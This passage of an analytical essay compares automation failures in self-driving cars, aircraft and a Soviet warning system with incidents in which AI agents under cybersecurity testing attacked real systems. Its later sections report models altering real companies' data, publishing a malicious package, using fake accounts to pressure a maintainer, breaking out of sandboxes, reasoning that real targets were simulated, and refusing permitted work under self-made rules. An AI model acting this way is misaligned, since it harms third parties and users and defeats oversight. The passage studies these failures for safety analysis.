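| Flooded 40 mph road, April | Water that it might not be able to cross | Slowed down and drove in |
| Closed freeway lanes, April to November | In some cases, not the signs or cones | Drove in, sometimes at speed |
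| Police officer directing traffic, May | The officer's signal to stop | Stopped, then drove off after losing sight of the officer |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that a car with no passengers detected potentially untraversable water on a flooded road and changed its speed, but still drove in. Waymo's California operating domain would not have excluded such a road, since it includes all rain. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving where and when fast roads were more likely to flood. CBS News reports that cars still entered flooded streets, leading the company to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May.

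The closed-lane incidents are the best public test of whether tighter limits work. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six cars that drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in April, and seven that drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco on May 18. Waymo says the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. In the terms used here, it missed the sign or didn't act on it.

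Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on June 25. Its cars then entered closed lanes another 11 times, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article about the company's filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Eight of these entries happened between October 1 and November 6, when Waymo narrowed the operating limits again. The other three happened on November 9. On November 11 California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". None of the 11 entries caused a collision or an injury.

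Regulation 157 gives construction as an example of an event that is very likely to happen, and the Phoenix closures had been planned ahead. Cars can repeatedly miss even a condition that engineers can write down and check in principle.

In the case of the officer, the car correctly stopped at a junction. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and when the junction looked clear, the car drove off without a signal and hit another vehicle. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating the software to fix this on November 6. The car had recognized the situation but, in effect, lost track of it. An agent that reads a recall notice in the morning could make the same mistake in the afternoon if the notice is no longer in its working memory.

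### Missing totals

Waymo wrote most of this evidence. In a Part 573 report, the manufacturer gives the regulator its own account of what happened and why. Outside investigators reconstructed the crashes of an Uber test car in 2018 and a Cruise robotaxi in 2023, but they seldom do this for incidents without injuries. Those come to light when a police officer, a school district or a passenger with a phone happens to observe or record them. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after media reports, and judged it likely that similar incidents had happened before.

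The reports also rarely include how many times a car handled the same situation correctly. Eleven entries into closed lanes would be a miss rate of about 1% if the fleet met 1,000 closures in those weeks, and 0.01% if it met 100,000. Waymo does give the number of dark signals its cars crossed during the power cut, but not how many requests they made or how long they waited. Nobody reports needless stops either, so readers can't tell whether a software update made the cars better at recognizing closures or just more hesitant.

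Companies that test with a person at the wheel in California must report disengagements, in which the person takes over or the software gives up control. The reports include mileage, but the disengagement counts mix causes. According to Waymo's filing, its trained drivers may take over whenever they think it appropriate, for safety, to obey traffic law or out of regard for "community values", and they do so more often in unusual traffic. A driver may take over in a situation the software was about to handle, or fail to take over in one that neither noticed. Most of the cases above involved cars with no driver to take over.

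## Accident investigations of automation that treated an unforeseen case as routine

Accident investigators can often obtain a machine's logs and ask its designers what they had assumed. Investigators have published findings on three of the four cases below. The fourth is a 1983 Soviet missile alarm, on which the government published no report.

### A woman crossing away from a crosswalk

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo test car running driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator at the wheel was supposed to take over in an emergency.

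According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from its previous positions and a goal typical of its class. The software could give a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of moving along that lane, but it gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as stationary.

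The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from a pedestrian's movement that she was crossing, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's previous positions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
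| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors tracked the woman throughout, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it assigned her a new class, it discarded the evidence that she was walking across the road. The changing classifications were a sign that something was wrong while the car still had room to stop. NTSB's figures imply that the car was about 50 m from her 2.6 seconds before impact. It could have stopped in about 42 m, even within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake.

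When the software finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact. Her phone records show that she was streaming a television show, and she took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

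The software's designers had in effect assumed that people cross only at crosswalks. But Uber trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, operators told investigators that they met them routinely, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company had therefore foreseen the case, even though the software it authorized to drive had not been designed for it. A check of the operational design domain would not have caught the problem, because the speed, weather, road and hour were all within Uber's limits.

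### An impact classified as a side collision

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, and it attributed the taxi's impact with her to the other driver.

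The taxi then misclassified the impact as a side collision and pulled over, dragging the woman about 20 feet. It should have made an emergency stop, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the taxi had also misjudged its location and was already in the lane next to the curb.

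Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible because it clears the road. It also assumes that nobody is under the car, though this is an inference from the outcome, not a stated finding. The taxi had signs that someone might be. It had been tracking a pedestrian directly ahead, it registered an impact, and she dropped out of view of its lidar, the laser sensor it used to detect objects. Her feet and lower legs stayed visible to a side camera until the taxi stopped, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

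IoT World Today quotes the investigators as saying that an attentive human driver would have known that some sort of impact had occurred and would have checked before driving on. The driver would not have needed to know what he had hit, just as the fire commander who ordered his men out of the burning house knew only that something was wrong.

The car had no driver to notice what was happening, and investigators reconstructed the events from the recordings. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledges that the regulator accused it of failing to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

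The evidence has weaknesses. Cruise chose and paid the investigators, and Stanford CIS points out that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that wrote the main report, has both Cruise and GM as clients. Koopman (2024), an academic analysis of the crash, notes that this 109-page report concentrates on who knew what and who told whom. The 86-page technical analysis by Exponent is public only in redacted form.

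### False readings 1.2 seconds apart

On October 7, 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly pitched down. This threw unbelted people against the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, traced the pitch-down to how the Airbus A330's flight-control computers processed the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too high, the wing stalls and loses lift.

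Three separate units supplied the angle, and the computers handled disagreements between them as follows:

1. Normally, they used the average of units 1 and 2.
2. If either unit strayed too far from the middle of the three values, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a unit strayed for more than one second, they rejected it for the rest of the flight.
4. After the 1.2 seconds, they took the current average of units 1 and 2 again, without first comparing it with unit 3.

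The computers' 1.2-second safeguard dealt with a single false reading, called a spike, and a unit that stayed wrong. On this flight, unit 1 produced a spike lasting less than a second, and another was under way when the 1.2 seconds ended. In the ATSB's reconstruction, unit 1 then read 50.6° and unit 2 read 2.3°, so the computers used an average of about 26°. They responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall and pushed the nose down. For about two seconds, the captain's control stick had no effect.

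Using the middle value would have blocked the spike, but Airbus did not use it because the sensors for units 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the aircraft and can both be wrong in the same way when the aircraft slips sideways. Airbus had added the 1.2-second rule after a test flight in December 1991 exposed a related weakness.

Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but had seen very few on any one flight. It had considered spikes and other faults in a single unit and concluded that the method could handle them. The danger it identified was two units failing in the same way at once, which it calculated would happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

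The aircraft's systems had many signs that unit 1 was faulty. Two minutes before the nose dropped, all three primary flight-control computers logged a problem with unit 1's data. The unit marked some of its output as invalid, though not the angle of attack, and the other two units worked normally. The pilots also noticed problems, including warnings that the aircraft was flying too fast and warnings of a stall. The airspeed and altitude were fluctuating on the captain's display but not on the first officer's, so the captain stopped relying on his own. But none of the messages the pilots saw before the first pitch-down suggested a problem with the flight controls.

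After the nose dropped, the computers' self-checks found a discrepancy and passed control to another computer. That computer ran the same software and caused a second, milder pitch-down less than three minutes after the first. The spare could protect the aircraft if one computer broke, but not if all the computers shared a mistaken assumption.

### Sunlight reported as missiles

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The computers gave the warning their highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, reported it as a false alarm.

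The system's satellites watched American missile fields at a low angle, so that the hot exhaust of a rising missile would stand out against dark space. The design assumed that any bright spot there would be a missile. That night the sun, a satellite and a missile field lined up so that sunlight reflected off high clouds into the satellite's sensors. The computers' confidence rating did not catch the error because the reflection looked the way a launch was supposed to look.

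Petrov had information the computers did not use. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new and did not fully trust it, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. He later admitted he had not been certain. Soviet engineers afterwards had the system compare its readings with those of a satellite in a different orbit.

This account is less well supported than the others because it relies largely on the recollections of Petrov and his former commander, which became public in the 1990s. The NTSB and the ATSB, by contrast, could check what witnesses said against recorded data.

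### Missing categories and poor responses

The table sorts the four cases by the three steps of recognition.

| Case | Did the system take in the sign? | What did it conclude? | What did it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Yes, 5.6 seconds before impact | A vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, out of the car's way until the last moments | Sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Cruise, 2023 | Partly: it registered an impact and briefly detected her legs | A side collision | Pulled over with the woman under the car |
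| Qantas 72, 2008 | Yes, two minutes before the first pitch-down | A valid reading that meant the aircraft was close to a stall | Pushed the nose down, twice |
| Soviet warning system, 1983 | Yes, it registered the light | Missile launches, with the highest reliability | Raised the alarm, which Petrov reported as false |

In all four cases the system received some sign of the problem but misinterpreted it. A more sensitive detector would have helped more in some cases than in others.

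Recognizing that the situation was unforeseen would have helped most in the Cruise crash. The taxi already had a suitable response, the emergency stop, but didn't use it because it had misclassified the impact. Better sensing of the impact or of the woman's legs might have been enough, as might a rule to stay put after any impact until the car or a person had established what it hit.

Better classification would probably have saved the woman in Tempe too. When Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, the software classified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But by then Uber had also changed the software to allow for jaywalkers and to keep an object's history when its class changed, so the simulation can't show which improvement mattered most.

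The old software had a category for objects it could not identify. Open-set classifiers such as OpenMax are designed to provide that label, but it is useful only if it leads to caution. In Tempe it made matters worse, because the software assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was.

In the Qantas case, the computers detected the bad data. They could handle a unit that was wrong briefly or one that stayed wrong, but they had no rule for one that kept failing and recovering. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one unit cannot affect it, according to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*.

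The Soviet system had no category for reflected sunlight, and more sensitive sensors might only have raised the confidence level of its reports. The refund agent would have the same problem if it could classify goods only as faulty or not faulty.

A second source of information that did not rely on the failed assumption was often available. Ground radar did not depend on sunlight, and unit 3 on the Qantas flight was working properly. The Volvo in Tempe had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off during tests, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's.

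Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but the British firm Thatcham Research also recreated the crash on a test track with a motorized dummy. A standard Volvo of the same model either missed the dummy or slowed down significantly. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and left Volvo's system on.

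### Hindsight and cases without an accident

An accident investigation starts after a system has caused harm, so it can show how the system missed a case but not how often it misses such cases. Uber's operators routinely encountered jaywalkers, but nobody reported how often the software had driven towards one and left the pedestrian or the operator to prevent a collision. Without that number, one death in about 50,000 trips along the route is little evidence of how often the software missed jaywalkers.

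An unforeseen case can easily pass without an investigation, as the fault behind the Qantas accident did when it first occurred in September 2006, on the same aircraft and with the same unit. The ATSB found that occurrence in the airline's technical logs after the 2008 accident. Airbus had not known of any such event, so it had no reason to question its assumption about spikes. The fault occurred three times in more than 128 million hours of operation for that type of unit, and the aircraft pitched down only once.

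A design based on a mistaken assumption can still meet an official safety target. The pitch-down was the only one of its kind in over 28 million flight hours, a rate that met the certification requirement for a failure of that severity.

Hindsight makes the signs before the Tempe crash look clearer than they were. The NTSB's timeline follows the one object that turned out to matter, and doesn't show how often the other objects the software was tracking changed class without consequence. If that happened often, a rule to brake whenever an object's class kept changing would have produced constant false alarms. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

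The ATSB reviewed a sample of design manuals and checklists to see whether a diligent engineer would have found a warning about repeated spikes in them. Many stressed checking input values, and some mentioned intermittent faults, but none seemed to refer specifically to repeated spikes, which suggests the gap was hard to see in advance. Jaywalkers in a city were much easier to foresee, and the NTSB concluded that Uber should have managed that risk.

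Hindsight can make people's decisions look better than they were, just as it can make designers' decisions look worse. Petrov's reasoning looks excellent because no missiles arrived. But an officer who always dismissed a warning of five missiles would also have dismissed a real attack of five, and we can't tell from one night in 1983 how often that rule would be wrong.

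## Transcripts and usage records of AI agents

The recordings from the Uber car and the Qantas aircraft show which class or value the software chose at each moment. The transcript of a language-model agent also contains the reasoning it wrote before each action. Researchers can look there for the point where the agent suspected something was wrong, and restart the model from that point to see whether it would do the same again. The most closely studied transcripts come from cybersecurity tests at Anthropic, where the company had told its models one of its operating assumptions, which was false.

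### A simulation with an open connection

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The tests run without the safeguards that would stop a customer from using the model this way. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a model had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations, three in all.

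Each prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, both believed this, but a misconfiguration had left the model with internet access. The prompts set no limits on where the model could look for the flag, which would have been harmless if it had been unable to reach real systems.

Unlike the shop owner's agent, Anthropic's models were given the assumption in writing. That gave them something definite to check, but also a reason to distrust any sign that it was false. The builders of these exercises add realistic details on purpose, so a realistic target was not clear evidence that the prompt was wrong.

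Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its session on the intended target without finding the flag, then came across a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one. It wrote that this was a real website with real users, but went on to download and change their records. It made the same mistake in four runs. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and expected a fictional company to install it. When it ran into the registry's bot protection, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". At the next step it wrote that publishing there would be a real attack and not okay, but then it reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. It did not recognize the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, though they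 were genuine, and it took the computers' date of 2026, which was correct, as proof that the scene was staged. More than 1,300 actions later, it published the package, and 15 real systems installed it.

The third model was an internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target shut down on schedule after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet and ran tests to find out whether the connection was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet and attacked what it took for other contestants' targets. Later it saw the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

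A fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light only in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to stop, but a fault in the test software blocked the command. It tried seven more times to end the exercise. It also broke into a third party's machine, which it believed was part of the exercise.

| Model | Did it take in the sign? | What did it conclude? | Did it change what it did? |
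|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Barely: 1% of its reasoning passages raise the possibility | The machines belong to the exercise | No |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | The company is real, but part of the exercise | No |
| Mythos 5 | Yes | Perhaps the real internet, then a simulation | No |
| Research model | Yes | A copy of the internet, then a real company | Yes, after it had broken in |

The early Opus 4.6 tried to stop, as a principal would want, but it did so because the exercise was broken. It never concluded that its new targets were unrelated to the exercise.

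### A search for one kind of mistake

Anthropic found the fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the July review had missed. In September the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including other tests, training runs and the logs of subordinate agents. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. Anthropic reports that the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

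That is reassuring about this particular failure. But Anthropic could use a program to search for web addresses only because it already knew which assumption had failed. The same search would miss an agent that paid out 800 refunds during a recall, since its transcripts would look normal. The denominator is also missing, as it was in the reports on self-driving cars. Anthropic doesn't say how often a model reached the internet unexpectedly and stopped by itself, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from the seven runs that went wrong.

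### Rerunning the same situations

Anthropic's researchers also cut the transcripts off at chosen points, edited what the model had seen, and let it continue from there many times. The table shows how often each model continued its course of action.

| Model and starting point | What the researchers changed | Reruns in which it went on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Nothing | About 45% |
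| | Added signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| | Added a line stating that the host was on the public internet | 0%, though 22% looked for a simulated way to publish |
| Opus 4.7, having just found the company | Nothing | About 69% |
| | Added a record showing that the business was years old | About 67% |
| | Added a notice that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all only reading |
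| | Added a note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Research model, having recognized the company | Nothing | 94.5% |
| | Made the company look fictitious | 100% |
| | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | 0% |

The added signs raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on hardly changed. In terms of the three steps, the evidence led Mythos 5 to a half-formed conclusion but had almost no effect on its behavior.

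Opus 4.7 already believed that the company was real, so further evidence of that made no difference. It was wrong about permission. When the researchers asked whether it was authorized to use the system, it said yes in 75% of cases. When they asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, it admitted every time that it had none. The second question was leading, so the admission is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, the model brought up ownership or permission unprompted in only 1.5% of the reruns. Of the four incidents, this one is most like the kettle case, because the agent had the facts right but was wrong about what its principal had arranged.

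In July, Anthropic called the research model the most encouraging of the three because it stopped without prompting. The reruns suggest that this was luck. When restarted from the point where it had recognized the company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

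The research model behaved much better when researchers added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, provided it gave a valid reason. When rerun from the point where its target went down, it abandoned the task every time within four turns. When rerun from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it abandoned the task within ten turns in 40% of reruns. This result is consistent with Ji and colleagues' suspicion that coding agents ask more questions when their software makes asking an obvious option.

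Each of these reruns begins with a long record of the model's own earlier actions, some of them already harmful, and that record may lead the model to keep behaving badly. Language models also graded most of the results. For these reasons, Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage.

### A reasonable belief or a biased one

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their disposition to act as their developers intend. It said the models had believed their prompt, "arguably reasonably". By September 9 the company had changed its mind, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the behavior to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue,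 and to recklessness in pursuing a task. The open connection remained the immediate cause.

The July reading has more merit than the September one suggests. Suppose a model thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the prompt is wrong about the internet, and each sign it meets is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent signs would make the real internet about twice as probable as the simulation. But the signs are not independent, because an elaborate simulation would explain all of them. Mythos 5 assumed such a simulation when it wrote that it was in a "very elaborate simulated-internet environment". Training may also have taught it to expect a simulation. Anthropic notes that many training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one is usually correct.

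One of Anthropic's main pieces of evidence for bias is open to the same objection. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident without the preceding context, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31%. But the copies had not read a prompt that ruled out internet access, and a sensible reader of that prompt would also judge the results differently. Part of the gap therefore comes from proper use of what the principal said, and the comparison can't show how much.

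Other results are harder to explain as honest trust in the prompt:

- **Who was listening.** Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, and in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators would not read.
- **Time since the plan.** Soon after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of answers. By action 250 this had fallen to about 15%, although the evidence for the real internet had grown.
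- **Time since a reminder.** A message that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped it in 90% of reruns if the message came immediately before its next action, and in 40% if three turns came between.

None of these changes bears on whether the internet was real. Anthropic calls the last one a momentum effect and found it in all three incidents it examined closely. The doctors who settled on a diagnosis and kept treating it behaved similarly.

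In one exchange, the researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it replied that 5% had been a lazy hedge and that the true figure was 1% to 2% or less. By Chow's rule, if harm to a stranger's systems is 100 times as bad as losing the flag, the model should stop whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1%. Its first estimate was five times that threshold, so by that rule it should have stopped even without knowing whether the target was real. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back in 7%.

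It is less clear whether the model was deceiving itself or anyone else. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its choices. Anthropic applied a tool that translates internal activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model had written that the environment was simulated, the tool's output indicated that it was real. The tool can invent things, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

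The simplest explanation of all this is that the prompt led Mythos 5 and the research model to believe at first that they were in a simulation, and something else made Mythos 5 hold on to that belief. A developer that finds bias in its own models has less reason to exaggerate than one that clears them, which counts slightly in favor of the September diagnosis. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* proposes a third reading, that the fault lay in the supply chain for evaluations, since the same outside partner built all four exercises. That explains well why the connection was open, but not why one model tested the internet at length while another never did.

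Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation of the incidents by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published the results by late November 2026. It has since published two other pieces of work on the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on that risk report alone. The other, a November study, measured how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and is separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

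### A test with the internet left on

Another incident, at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), helps distinguish the two readings because the institute had deliberately given its test agents internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes this as standard for AISI's cyber tests at the time. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute also had not told the models to avoid the internet. It is therefore unlikely that the models acted as they did because they trusted a prompt that said they had no connection.

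UK AISI found that 10 of 122 runs included actions outside the scope of the test. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed.

The institute's researchers then rebuilt the situation as a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

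The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that the model never made the opposite mistake of giving a faulty argument that its targets were real. A model that was merely confused should sometimes err in both directions.

The researchers also edited the summary of earlier work that the model continued from, so that it described the target as a real person unconnected with the test, but the attack rate did not fall. In Anthropic's reruns, a plain statement that the host was on the public internet always stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package. The momentum effect could explain the difference, since Anthropic's statement was at the top of the latest result, while the institute's was part of a summary. Nobody has tested this, and the two situations also differ in other ways.

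Replays of the original incident show that the behavior was not due to chance. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in Anthropic's analysis, Mythos 5 began the attack on the project in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

### Newer models and suspected tests

Anthropic gave its newer models a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor tried to provoke such actions, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

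In every run where the newer models did serious harm, they had expressed a belief that the environment was a simulation. They were right, which limits what the exercise can show, because a model that reasons "this is fake, so I may" writes the same sentence as a model that has correctly spotted a test. Earlier experiments found that models can often tell tests from real use but also mistake real sessions for tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count harmful behavior as evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation.

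The newest models do better still on a related test of more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by leaving its deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model, Fable 5.2, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real settings harder to predict. The improvement may come from better training or from better detection of tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which.

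Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. One monitor, itself a language model, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning. When it could see only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. The reasoning that led the agent to act also led the monitor to accept many of the actions, so the monitor was not an independent check in the way that ground radar was for Petrov.

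### Stopping too late and stopping too soon

Anthropic considers these behaviors unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But they arise when a task has no permitted solution, which is less unusual. In simulated software, data and operations work that a model could not finish without probing or crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions behind its harsher capture-the-flag exercise arise in real use. That frequency would matter more than any of these rates to a company that wants to deploy an agent.

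Anthropic's choice between two trained versions partly explains the behaviour of Mythos 5. The first version trained on tasks with a genuine obstacle, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second did not train on those tasks and was also penalised for unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic suspected that the tasks made models lazy, its employees found the second version much more usable, and it released that one. It now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on more such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, against 4.1 for the released model.

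The shop owner would face the same choice on a smaller scale. An agent that asks about every chipped mug is tiresome, so she would be tempted to reward it for not asking. She would notice the benefit every day, but the harm only when a product was recalled and the agent didn't ask her about it.

More cautious models have their own failures. In November 2026 some users complained that Claude left their work unfinished, and some accused Anthropic of training it to sabotage them. The company denied this. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that company representative Edwin Arbus attributed the complaints to excessive caution. He said that in long sessions the model sometimes writes rules for itself and follows them so strictly that it refuses actions it is allowed to take. Anthropic had seen the same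 behavior in its own work, and in models without the latest changes to training. These are false alarms about limits the agent invented itself.

The article also reports that, in tests, Mythos 5.2 left feasible programming work unfinished in 6% to 13% of sessions of medium and high complexity, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. On open-ended research tasks of medium complexity, it stopped without running the experiment in 63% of sessions. Anthropic had held back some abilities that could speed up the development of new AI systems, so caution may not be the only cause of the 63% figure. Changes to the instructions and to the software around the model reduced the early stops.

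Those rates come from tests in which somebody knew that the model could have finished the work. A log of ordinary use can show how often an agent stopped or asked a question, and what it asked. Whether the stop was necessary depends on facts about the user's wishes that the log may not contain. Situations the agent failed to recognize are harder to count, because it carries on and the record looks like that of any other job.
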